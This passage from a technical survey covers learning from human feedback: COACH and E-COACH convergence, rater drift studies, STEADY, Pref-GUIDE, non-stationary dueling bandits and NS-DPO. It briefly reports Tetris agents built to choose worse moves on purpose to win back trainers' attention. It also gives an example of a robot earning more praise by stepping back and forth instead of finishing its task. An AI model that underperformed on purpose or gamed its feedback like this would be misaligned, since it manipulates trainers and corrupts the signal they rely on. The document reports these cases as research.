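$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla\pi(a_{t-D}|s_{t-D})}{\pi(a_{t-D}|s_{t-D})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta f e$$

Here $D$ is the assumed feedback delay in steps, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The trace gives a weight of 1 to the action taken $D$ steps ago, $\lambda$ to the one before it, $\lambda^2$ to the one before that, and so on.

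On the TurtleBot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, MacGlashan and colleagues set $D$ to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds, and $\lambda$ to 0.95 for ordinary presses. If the trainer actually took 0.6 seconds to respond, the action they meant would come about 12 steps before the one that got full weight, and would get a weight of $0.95^{12}$, or 0.54. Unlike TAMER's credit window, which gives no credit to actions outside it, the trace always gives some credit to the action the trainer meant, however slow the response. However, it gives more credit to later actions that the trainer didn't mean.

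The trainer could also give a stronger reward worth +4, which used a second trace with $\lambda = 0.9999$. At that rate, an action's weight takes almost four minutes to halve. Training took less than two minutes per behaviour, so this reward applied to nearly everything the robot had done. Using a technique borrowed from animal training, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave the stronger reward for the whole sequence. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

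COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried. TAMER learned three, but not the one taught by luring or the one that combined two separately trained skills. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for, so untrained users might not do as well with it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learned Minecraft tasks from raw images in 10 to 15 minutes. The trainers could only send +1 or −1, so they could reduce their praise only by giving it less often. In the robot example, a trainer who pressed +1 for 5% of the correct actions would give the same average feedback as one who gave each of them 0.05.

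### What the convergence proofs cover

Shah and colleagues asked whether COACH would still learn the right policy if trainers gave other kinds of feedback. They considered three kinds, one at a time, and proposed a variant called E-COACH (episodic COACH).

| Trainer's feedback | COACH | E-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: the immediate reward for the action | Converges, but possibly to a worse policy | Converges |
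| Policy: 1 if the action is what the trainer would do, otherwise 0 | Converges, but possibly to a worse policy | Converges |
| Advantage: how much the action improves on current behaviour | Should converge, by MacGlashan and colleagues' argument | Converges |

The difference comes from discounting. In many reinforcement learning problems, a reward is multiplied by a discount factor $\kappa$ below 1 for each step of delay. COACH does not apply this discount. In Shah and colleagues' example, going left earns 4 now and 10 one step later, while going right earns 10 now. With $\kappa = 0.5$, left is worth $4 + 5 = 9$, so right is better, but COACH counts left as 14.

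E-COACH multiplies each update by $\kappa^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the attempt began. It also sets $\lambda$ to 1, so the trace doesn't fade within an attempt and every action gets credit for all the feedback that follows it. With reward feedback, this credit adds up to $Q$, which the policy gradient uses. With advantage feedback, the later terms average zero because advantages are measured relative to the policy's own average, so only the action's own advantage is left. If a trainer gave exact and immediate advantages for every action, a trace would therefore only add noise.

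With $\kappa = 0.99$, the discount gives feedback on step 300 about 5% of the weight of feedback on the first step. On the TurtleBot, step 300 would come ten seconds into an attempt. A trainer who only wants the task completed, and doesn't care whether a reward comes a few seconds sooner, may therefore be better off with COACH.

E-COACH is also guaranteed to converge only to a local optimum, which no small change would improve, or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some small changes would still help. The proof assumes that the trainer is consistent and treats the policy as fixed during an attempt, although E-COACH updates it at every step. E-COACH doesn't account for the trainer's reaction time. To give advantage feedback, the trainer would also have to know the agent's policy, which in practice they can only estimate by watching.

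The result for policy feedback also assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for collecting praise, which a local optimum doesn't guarantee, and that praise continues forever. Suppose instead that praise ends when the robot reaches a goal three correct steps away, and that $\kappa$ is 0.9. Going straight there earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. A robot that takes two correct steps and then keeps stepping back and forth earns about 5.74, because it gets 1 for each step forward and loses nothing for each step back. MacGlashan and colleagues saw Q-learning fall into loops of this kind when it received fixed praise for correct actions.

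### When the trainer mixes the three

A real trainer may reward an outcome, then correct a wrong turn, then praise an improvement. None of the theorems covers this mixture, but the algebra suggests that a constant mixture would be safe, because the update is proportional to the feedback and so mixing feedback mixes the updates in the same proportions. Reward and advantage feedback push the policy in the same direction on average. Policy feedback pushes it towards the trainer's target. If that target also earns the most reward, all three types of feedback have the same best policy.

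A mixture that varies from place to place is riskier. Suppose a trainer praises every correct step in the hall but praises only improvements in the kitchen. Once the robot is competent, correct steps earn 1 in the hall and almost nothing in the kitchen, so E-COACH could learn to linger in the hall. The same problem could arise if a trainer praised the easy parts of a task out of habit and judged the hard parts by progress.

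### When the trainer stops responding

In COACH, silence counts as feedback of zero and doesn't change the policy. TAMER also skips the update when the trainer is silent. Knox and Stone explain that the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left. Neither algorithm can distinguish a satisfied trainer from a bored one. In the two-action example, if the trainer stops giving feedback when the robot stays 80% of the time, the robot will keep making the mistake the other 20% of the time.

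In *How humans teach agents*, Knox and colleagues had some Tetris agents deliberately choose worse moves when feedback became less frequent, to try to win back the trainer's attention. Among people who had trained their agents well, this seemed to draw slightly more feedback, though the evidence was weak (p < 0.1). But across all participants, agents that always chose the move they rated highest learned to clear more lines than those that sometimes chose worse moves.

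Another option is to keep learning from old feedback. Arumugam and colleagues store stretches of behaviour with the trainer's responses and reuse them in later updates. They use importance ratios, as GRPO does, but the trainer gave the stored feedback relative to an earlier policy. If the trainer praised a mediocre action while the agent was still doing badly, replaying that praise makes the action more likely even after the agent has learned something better.

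A system can also train a model to predict the trainer's feedback and use those predictions after the trainer leaves, as Zhang and colleagues do in GUIDE. They assume that feedback depends only on the situation and the action. If the trainer's standards rose during training, the model learns a blend of the early and late standards and keeps applying it.

Ji and Chen examined data from GUIDE's 50 trainers for signs that feedback changes as the learner improves. In the two maze games, similar stretches of play often received very different ratings. They attribute the differences to shifting standards, but their plots don't show when each rating was given, so inattention or noise could also explain them.

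Pref-GUIDE deals with trainers' changing standards by comparing ratings only with others from the same five seconds. Each window of ten ratings gives 45 comparisons, and ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as ties. If a trainer has become stricter by the same amount for everything, the change cancels out within a window. When the trainer's feedback was good, the resulting reward model guided further training better than a model fitted to the raw ratings. However, the method never directly compares a clumsy early attempt with a skilled later one, so the reward model has to infer from many small differences how much better the later attempt was.

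## How people's judgements shift during training

People raise their standards when a learner improves, but their judgements also shift when the learner stays the same, because they get tired or bored, use the rating scale differently, or want something new. Researchers have measured tiredness and changes in scoring habits over minutes and hours. A lasting change in what people want from a system is much harder to find in the data, although one early experiment ran long enough to look for it.

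### Five months of feedback for Cobot

Cobot, the program whose declining feedback Knox and Stone cited, operated in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users talked and acted by typing commands. It spent most of its time in a busy public room. In *Cobot* (2000), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let it act on its own initiative and learn from people's reactions. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, commenting on the mood of the room or starting a "roll call", a word game in which users signed up to a phrase they agreed with. Users could type a command to reward or punish it, and a virtual hug counted as a weaker reward.

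Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, so about one action in 20 drew a response. It learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of the users in the room.

A successful learner would normally earn more reward over time, but Cobot's average reward fell. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. One is that LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so their tastes changed, and a feature that excited them at first could later irritate them. The other is that satisfied users saw no need to keep responding.

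The evidence for satisfaction comes from two of Cobot's most dedicated trainers, Users M and S. User M gave 594 of the responses, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for M with a probability of 0.99. For S, it learned to comment on the room with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 by random choice. Both users responded less and less even as Cobot learned what they liked. Isbell and colleagues based their evidence for changing tastes on their own experience as LambdaMOO users and called the effect "difficult to quantify".

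Rewards minus punishments fell over time, but so did the total feedback from Cobot's users. If many users had turned against Cobot's habits and punished them, total feedback would not have fallen. Users mostly went quiet, perhaps because they were satisfied, bored or no longer interested in training a program. Only 15 users gave 50 or more responses, so there is too little data to follow most individuals over time.

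*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes a user, O, who seemed to dislike roll calls, especially when Cobot kept repeating the same one. To a learner that ignored the past, such a user would appear to change their mind, accepting a roll call on one occasion and punishing it on the next. Cobot kept track of whether it had already used a phrase, so it could represent O's reaction as a fixed dislike of repetition. Some apparent drift in preferences may likewise disappear if a reward model's input includes what the person has recently seen.

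### The same clip, a quarter of an hour later

A more controlled test is to show people the same behaviour twice. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, asked 90 crowdworkers to judge 200 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers labelled each move good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The second 100 clips were identical to the first 100, but nobody told the workers. The job took about half an hour, and the robot couldn't improve during it because the clips were recordings.

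Workers who used the two labels gave a clip the same label both times in 76.3% of cases. Those who used the scale repeated their exact score in only 25.2% of cases, but came within two points of it in 77.7%.

Many of the workers had shifted their standards, although this disagreement doesn't show that on its own. Someone who mislabelled about 14% of the clips at random would also agree with themselves 76% of the time. But at that error rate, a worker's share of "good" labels would change by more than five percentage points between the two halves about a quarter of the time, because random mistakes tend to cancel out in an average. In the experiment, the share changed by that much for 33 of the 45 workers (73%).

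Of the 90 workers, 48 became noticeably more generous and 26 became stricter, so a developer couldn't correct everyone by subtracting the same amount. Among the 45 scorers, 27 gave significantly different feedback in the second half than in the first, compared with 15 of the 45 labellers. On average, a scorer's pattern of feedback differed significantly from that of 84% of the other scorers, which helps explain why switching raters can look like a shift in one rater's judgement.

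### Accuracy over a session

A robot move was good mainly if it brought the arm closer to the button, so the workers' feedback could be checked against an objective standard. Yu and colleagues checked it this way to compare labels with scores, but they don't report whether the workers' judgement got better or worse between the two halves. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) did track accuracy over a session, in a task that also had right answers. It used CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 workers' accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Harder photographs can't explain the drops, because other workers labelled the same ones accurately.

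Workers' accuracy dropped in different ways. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around photographs 100 to 120 and then fully recovered. A third improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then slipped and partly recovered. No single correction for time spent working would fit all three.

Drops this large are rare in a job this short. The 18 workers who had one make up 0.7% of the total, and if everyone had the average accuracy throughout, chance alone would produce one or two. Chance could account for a few more, since less accurate workers' scores vary more from one half of the job to the other.

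Nine of the 18 passed the dataset's attention checks. Each session had only ten checks, and the pass mark was 75%. If half of the checks fall in each half of the session, a worker who answers all the early ones correctly and has a 70% chance on each late one will still pass about 84% of the time.

The effect can be larger in harder work. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Tiredness is one explanation, but the radiologists may also have become more cautious. A radiologist who flags more scans will clear fewer healthy ones and may catch more cancers.

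### Repeated ratings of chatbot replies

When people rate a chatbot's replies, there is often no right answer, and they may not have a firm opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues divide such ratings into four types. Non-attitudes come from people with no opinion, constructed preferences are opinions formed on the spot, measurement artifacts come from misreading or misunderstanding the task, and genuine preferences are real opinions that may still be unsettled.

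The researchers searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for cases in which the same person had rated the same reply more than once. They kept the 44 cases in which the prompt and model were also the same and the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points.

| Type | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
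| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a user's political statement | 63, 85 |

The study doesn't show that only one shift in 44 reflects what people really want. The researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the percentages don't apply to ratings in general. They also sorted the cases without asking the raters. They classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one rating to another.

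The four types also don't include someone who has changed their mind. The researchers coded five features of each case, but not the order of the ratings or the time between them. A person who liked a chatbot's cheerful greeting at first but was sick of it by the third week might rate it 100, then 50, then 10, and would count as having no attitude under this scheme.

Cleaning the data by dropping inconsistent raters could remove the people whose wishes have changed, and it can also shift the average rating. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Part of that gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

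### Shifts that many raters share

Some shifts may affect a whole workforce. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They offer this as a hypothesis, with five predictions and a plan for testing it, and have not measured any such effect. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they acknowledge that little is known about people who compare chatbot replies. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing material, but outsiders can't test this because it requires companies' private records of individual raters.

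A shift shared by many raters would matter even if it were small. Suppose a fifth of all comparisons come from raters under strain, who choose the more comforting of two replies 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. If raters would normally split evenly between the two, the comforting reply now wins 53% of the time. Collecting more comparisons would average out random mistakes, but not this shift.

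A reward model that fits the 53% exactly gives the comforting reply an extra reward of about 0.12. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, this multiplies the odds of that reply by $e^{0.12/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.2$ the factor is about 1.8, so a policy that would have chosen the comforting reply half the time now chooses it about 65% of the time. The size of the original shift is illustrative, but the same calculation applies to any bias that raters share.

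Shared working conditions also make it harder to measure the shift. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. They may also agree because they share the same strain, so high agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

### Telling a tired rater from a changed wish

A developer wants to filter out fatigue and changes in scoring habits, but follow changes in what people want. These can look the same in a stream of comparisons. Suppose raters choose the long reply 73% of the time. If they get tired and answer 40% of the questions at random, the figure drops to 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 64%. It would also drop to 64% if everyone stayed alert but liked long replies less, with the difference in reward shrinking from 1 to 0.57. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind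 can't show which happened.

Anchor questions can distinguish random answering from a change in taste. These are pairs in which one reply is clearly better, for example because the other gets a simple sum wrong. If alert raters choose the better reply 98% of the time, raters who answer 40% of questions at random will choose it only 79% of the time. If only their taste in length has changed, the figure will stay at 98%. The developer can also use the anchors to correct the data. A score of 79% implies that 40% of the answers were random, and adjusting the other comparisons for this brings the long reply's share of choices back to 73%.

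Anchor questions catch carelessness, but they can miss a change in preference, because a rater under strain who has come to prefer comforting replies can still spot a wrong sum. To detect such a change, the developer has to repeat ordinary questions. Showing people the same pair of replies twice within a short time measures how much their answers vary when their preferences haven't changed. Showing it again later measures that variation plus any shift. In the assistant's case, users who saw a pair twice in the same week would give different answers about 39% of the time. If they saw it once before the change in week five and once after, their answers would differ about 61% of the time, mostly shifting toward short replies.

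People may remember a pair and repeat their earlier answer, so repeated pairs have to be spaced well apart. In Yu and colleagues' pilot, three robotics experts didn't notice the repeated clips, but a distinctive written reply is probably easier to recognise than another robot arm movement.

Repeating questions also helps to identify people who have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewording some questions and swapping the order of the two replies. An answer that changes with the wording or the order is a poor guide to what the person wants. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of paired ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100 and gave a reworded version a rating of 0.

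Time stamps can also help show why a rater's judgements changed. Fatigue tends to build up during a session and ease after a rest, while a changed preference should still be there the next morning. Comparing only the first few answers of each session therefore removes much of the effect of fatigue. A sudden change across many raters on the day the company issues new instructions probably comes from the instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for such jumps, and for drift that follows the share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work. Their hypothesis would be weaker if the labels stayed stable once the analysis allowed for topic, model version and instructions. Time stamps can't settle every case, because long-term strain may also persist overnight.

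Each possible cause should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Anchor questions | Ordinary questions shown again | After a rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or inattention | More mistakes | Answers become more random | Mostly recovers |
| Different use of the rating scale | Scores move, but choices don't | Scores all move in the same direction | May persist |
| No settled opinion | No change | Answers vary in no consistent direction | No change |
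| A new wish for short replies | No change | Short replies gain consistently | Persists |

A lasting shift towards short replies among long-serving raters may not reflect what users want, because the work itself may have changed the raters. To check, the developer could give the old questions to new raters from the same population. If they also prefer short replies, but new raters in the past didn't, the change probably goes beyond the labelling team. To detect shifts that the system causes in its own users, the developer needs to compare them with people who haven't used it.

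The tests need about 400 independent comparisons from before the change and 400 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 73% to 64%. Many preference datasets couldn't support the analysis because they contain few repeated questions or don't identify the raters reliably.

When a rater's pattern of errors is already known, time alone can help a lot in predicting their accuracy. Mou and colleagues trained a system to decide whether to label each photograph itself or pass it to a simulated annotator, whose accuracy followed the curve of one of the three real workers. Allowing for changes over time raised overall accuracy by between 0.9 and 3.3 percentage points. Most of this gain came from learning the curve in advance. Feedback on whether the annotator's recent answers were right added at most 0.36 points, or up to 0.58 when the annotator's accuracy temporarily dropped in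 a way the system hadn't seen in training. The three curves were so different that a system trained on one worker may not do as well with another.

### Repairing a moving scale

Yu and colleagues' method, STEADY, tries to make use of scores even though people's use of the scale is unstable. It divides a person's scores into two groups, for moves they liked and moves they disliked. It splits the first 20 scores at their average, then puts each new score into whichever group keeps the groups' averages further apart. Suppose the liked group contains scores of 8 and 9, the disliked group contains 2 and 3, and the person gives a 7. Adding it to the liked group leaves the averages 5.5 points apart, while adding it to the disliked group leaves them 4.5 apart, so STEADY counts the 7 as approval. It also weights each score according to its distance and direction from the centre of its group.

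The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. The total reward for a run could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY averaged 4.2 points more than those trained on good-or-bad labels and 5.1 more than those trained on the raw scores. STEADY also beat two simpler ways of turning scores into labels, by 5.0 points for a fixed cut-off at a score of 5 and by 6.1 for a cut-off that followed the average of the worker's last 20 scores.

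The moving cut-off did worst, although it was the one designed to follow a worker's recent standards, probably because it labels some moves bad even when all the recent moves are good. If a worker scores a run of good moves between 7 and 9, the 7s fall below the average and count as criticism. STEADY never discards old scores, so it would be slow to follow a real change in someone's standards. Its advantage probably comes more from fitting each person's use of the scale and keeping some information about how strongly they felt than from correcting drift. Yu and colleagues say that changes over longer periods still need study.

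Pref-GUIDE avoids the moving cut-off by comparing ratings only within the same five seconds. It ranks a 7 below a 9 without labelling the 7 as bad. Ji and Chen tested the resulting reward models by using them to continue training agents after the human trainers had left, for 15 minutes in the bowling game and 50 minutes in the two maze games.

The agents did worse when the researchers removed the window and compared ratings from across the whole session. If the ratings had only been noisy, distant comparisons should have been easier to learn from, because an agent's behaviour usually differs more between the start and end of a session than within five seconds. This result is therefore better evidence of shifting standards than the researchers' plots of similar behaviour that received different ratings. The agents also did worse when slightly different ratings no longer counted as ties.

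With feedback from the 15 trainers who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE beat a reward model fitted to the raw ratings in all three games. With all 50 trainers, it fell slightly behind in one of the maze games, so short windows can't make up for poor feedback. A second version combines people's judgements by comparing two stretches of play with each of the 50 trainers' reward models and using the average vote as the label. It did best overall, and in both maze games it even beat an expert-designed reward.

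Averaging votes works well for a game in which everyone agrees on the goal. With a chatbot, it would also dilute the judgements of people who want something different, including the first to change their minds.

Comparing ratings within short windows doesn't solve the problem of changing preferences. If a rater who preferred long replies starts to prefer short ones, the ratings will favour long replies in the early windows and short replies in the later ones. A reward model that weights all the windows equally will treat length as irrelevant.

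## Following preferences that drift

A learner can follow changing preferences by giving recent judgements more weight than old ones. Its estimates are then noisier because they rely on fewer judgements. How quickly it should discount old judgements depends on how fast preferences change and how noisy each judgement is.

### How much of the past to use

Suppose a learner estimates a preference by averaging the last $W$ judgements. The preference moves steadily by $v$ from one judgement to the next, and individual judgements scatter around its current value with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The judgements in the average are about $W/2$ steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind by $vW/2$. The scatter adds a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{W}$. Together,

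$$\text{error} \approx \frac{vW}{2} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{W}}$$

This slightly overstates the total, because the lag and the scatter sometimes cancel out. A longer window increases the lag and reduces the scatter. The sum is smallest where its derivative, $v/2 - \sigma/(2W^{3/2})$, equals zero, which gives

$$W = \left(\frac{\sigma}{v}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{error} \approx \frac{3}{2}\,(v\sigma^2)^{1/3}$$

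With $\sigma = 1$ and $v = 0.001$, the best window is 100 judgements:

| Window W | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from lag | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Error from scatter | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

A developer doesn't need to know the speed of the drift precisely. Halving or doubling the length of the best window raises the error only from 0.15 to 0.17, but a window ten times too long more than triples the error.

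Because of the cube root in the formula, the error is harder to reduce when preferences drift. Halving it takes four times as many judgements if preferences are fixed, but if they drift, a developer has to collect judgements eight times as fast, so that the preference moves only an eighth as far between one judgement and the next.

For the assistant's users, we track how often the long reply wins. A single comparison has a standard deviation of about 0.44. If the win rate fell steadily by 0.001 per comparison, it would take about 460 comparisons to go from 0.73 to 0.27. The best window for estimating the win rate would be 58 comparisons, with an error of about nine percentage points. Any feedback delay would make the estimate lag further behind the true rate.

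### Windows, forgetting factors and restarts

A sliding window counts the last $W$ judgements equally and ignores the rest. A forgetting factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, instead reduces the weight of judgements gradually, so that one $k$ steps old has a weight of $\gamma^k$. The average age of the weighted judgements is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and they carry as much information as $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ equally weighted ones. For $\gamma = 0.98$, these figures are 49 and 99, almost the same as for a window of 100. The trade-off is therefore the same, with $1-\gamma$ replacing $2/W$.

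The two methods respond differently to a sudden change. If the assistant's users switch overnight from preferring long replies to preferring short ones, a window of 100 needs 50 comparisons before the new preference outweighs the old. A forgetting factor of 0.98 needs only about 35. But after 100 comparisons, the window contains no outdated judgements, while the forgetting factor still gives them 13% of the weight.

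When a learner restarts, it discards everything and begins again. *DARLING* (2026) distinguishes between restarts planned from a known variation budget and restarts triggered by evidence of a change. A typical detector compares the average before and after each possible time of change, and restarts the learner if some difference is too large to be chance. If the detector requires a difference of four standard errors, a fall from 0.73 to 0.27 triggers a restart after about 15 comparisons, but a fall from 0.73 to 0.64 takes about 400.

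Detection therefore suits large, sudden changes. It also requires the learner to keep testing options it has stopped using, since it can't otherwise tell whether they have improved. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) combines a detector with a schedule of forced exploration and any learning algorithm designed for fixed rewards. The developer doesn't have to know in advance how much rewards will change, or redesign the learning algorithm.

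All of these methods are wasteful when old preferences come back. If users want short replies on working days and long ones at weekends, a learner with a two-day memory has to relearn both every week. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) describes an alternative, which other researchers have used for periodic interests, in which one network generates the parameters of another.

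### What drift costs in duels

The same trade-off determines how well a learner can do when it also chooses which options people compare. Saha and Gupta (2021) studied this problem for $K$ options over $T$ rounds in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*. They measured change by the number of times the win rates switch, $S$, and by the variation $V$, which adds up the largest change in any win rate from each round to the next. This $S$ is unrelated to the synchronization interval in the GRPO experiments.

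The DEX3.S algorithm has two players, each of which picks one option for the duel. Each player keeps a weight for every option and usually picks options with large weights. After the duel, it raises the weight of its chosen option according to the result, with a larger adjustment for options it rarely picks. The algorithm then gives every option a tiny share of the total weight. Without this step, an option that had lost for 100,000 rounds could have so little weight that it would take a very long time to recover after people's tastes changed.

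Ignoring logarithms, they proved that the dynamic regret is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{SKT} \quad \text{for } S \text{ switches}, \qquad V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3} \quad \text{for variation } V$$

They also proved that no algorithm can improve on either rate in the worst case.

The formula for switches follows from treating each stretch between them as a new problem. A stretch of $T/S$ rounds adds regret of about $\sqrt{KT/S}$, so $S$ stretches add about $\sqrt{SKT}$. For gradual change, Saha and Gupta divide the run into intervals of $\Delta$ rounds. Relearning in every interval adds total regret of about $T\sqrt{K/\Delta}$, and drift within the intervals adds about $V\Delta$. These two amounts are equal when $\Delta$ is about $K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives the second formula.

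Dividing that formula by $T$ gives an average regret per round of $(KV/T)^{1/3}$. Since $V/T$ is the average drift per round, this matches the cube root from the window calculation, with an extra factor of $K^{1/3}$ because the learner divides its rounds among $K$ options.

With ten options, a million rounds and ten switches, the first formula gives a regret of 10,000, or 0.01 per round. With a variation of 10 instead of ten switches, the second gives about 46,000. Both formulas leave out constants, so they show how regret grows but don't predict its size.

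In simulations, regret grew at the predicted rates. But with ten options and ten switches, DEX3.S did only slightly better in long runs than both REX3, an older algorithm, and a version of DEX3.S without the shared weight. Under continuous drift, REX3 did almost as well as DEX3.S, although it has no guarantee for dynamic regret. The simulated switches usually changed win rates by only a few percentage points, so many may not have changed the best option.

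### When nobody knows how often preferences will change

DEX3.S reaches these rates only if the developer knows $S$ or $V$ beforehand, which is rarely the case. If $S$ is unknown, the regret bound rises to $S\sqrt{KT}$, about 32,000 in the example above.

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removes this requirement. It also counts only changes in the best option, the one that would beat each of the others in more than half of their duels. Suppose style A always beats B and C 55% of the time, while B wins every duel with C in odd rounds and loses every one in even rounds. B's win rate against C changes every round, but the assistant should show A throughout, so ANACONDA counts zero switches.

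ANACONDA shows random pairs from a set of options that still look good. It drops an option when another has beaten it over some stretch of rounds by more than chance would explain. It occasionally retests dropped options for a randomly chosen period, because one of them may have become the best. If it has dropped every option, preferences must have changed, so it restarts.

Its regret is at most of order $K\sqrt{ST}$, again ignoring logarithms, where $S$ now counts changes in the best option. The factor of $K$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$ is a weakness. If every switch changes the best option, this bound is lower than the DEX3.S bound for unknown $S$ only when there are more switches than options.

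Some changes in the best option hardly matter either, because the previous best is nearly as good or soon becomes best again. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore count a shift as significant only when each option has lost at least $\sqrt{K \times \text{length}}$ to the best available choices over some stretch of rounds since the last such shift. With ten options ($K = 10$) and a stretch of 1,000 rounds, the threshold is a loss of 100, or an average of 0.1 per round.

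*When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) proved that a learner can't always adapt to an unknown number of significant shifts. In the counterexample, A barely beats B and B barely beats C, but A beats C every time. A coin toss before each round decides whether these preferences or their exact reverse apply. B is always nearly as good as the best option, so no significant shift ever happens, and a learner that always showed B would have almost no regret. But every duel looks like a fair coin toss to the learner, even A against C, because A always wins under one set of preferences and always loses under the other. The learner therefore can't find out which option is B, and in the worst case its regret is at least $T/8$.

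This impossibility applies even if one option is best in every round. The learner can adapt if preferences satisfy two further conditions whenever A beats B and B beats C:

- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** A beats C by at least as large a margin as A beats B or B beats C.
- **The stochastic triangle inequality:** A's margin over C is no larger than the other two margins combined.

The counterexample violates only the triangle inequality, and Suk and Agarwal constructed another that violates only transitivity, so a learner needs both conditions. When both conditions hold, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KLT}$ for an unknown number $L$ of significant shifts, which also removes ANACONDA's extra factor of $\sqrt{K}$.

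The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. If A is worth 1 more than B, and B is worth 1 more than C, the preference probabilities exceed one half by 0.23 for A over B, 0.23 for B over C and 0.38 for A over C. A learner can therefore adapt to the kind of preferences RLHF usually assumes without knowing how often they will change. But the preferences of a group may not fit that model. When three groups of users rank three styles differently, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so there is no best option to follow.

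Knowing the budget can still help in other settings. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, studies ordinary bandits with noiseless rewards, where the learner has nothing to average but still has to check whether neglected options have improved. Zhang proves that no single policy can match every learner that knows its budget, and that the loss is at least of the order $(T/K)^{1/4}$.

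### How DPO learns from comparisons

Language-model developers often have a fixed set of dated comparisons and don't choose what to show next. For this case, *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, ICML 2025) adds a forgetting factor to DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons.

DPO starts from the policy that is best under a KL penalty, which gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

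$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any policy therefore implies a reward for each reply, which is high if the policy has made the reply more likely than it was under the reference policy. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so $Z$ cancels out. If people preferred reply $A_i$ to reply $B_i$ in comparison $i$, the implied difference is

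$$h_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B_i)}$$

and the model gives that choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{-h_i})$. DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-h_i}\right)$$

DPO gives the same result as a separate reward model if both fit the data perfectly. With $\beta = 0.2$ and only comparisons made since the change, DPO would therefore also cut the share of the assistant's replies that are long from 90% to 6%. With all ten weeks pooled, the implied reward difference is zero and the share stays at 90%.

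### Adding a forgetting factor

Son and colleagues' method, called non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, lets the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model depend on time, so that $R(A)$ becomes $R_t(A)$. The goal is a policy for the present, time $T$. A comparison from time $t_i$ still contains some information about it, but less if it is old, so NS-DPO minimises

$$\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\left(1 + e^{-h_i}\right)$$

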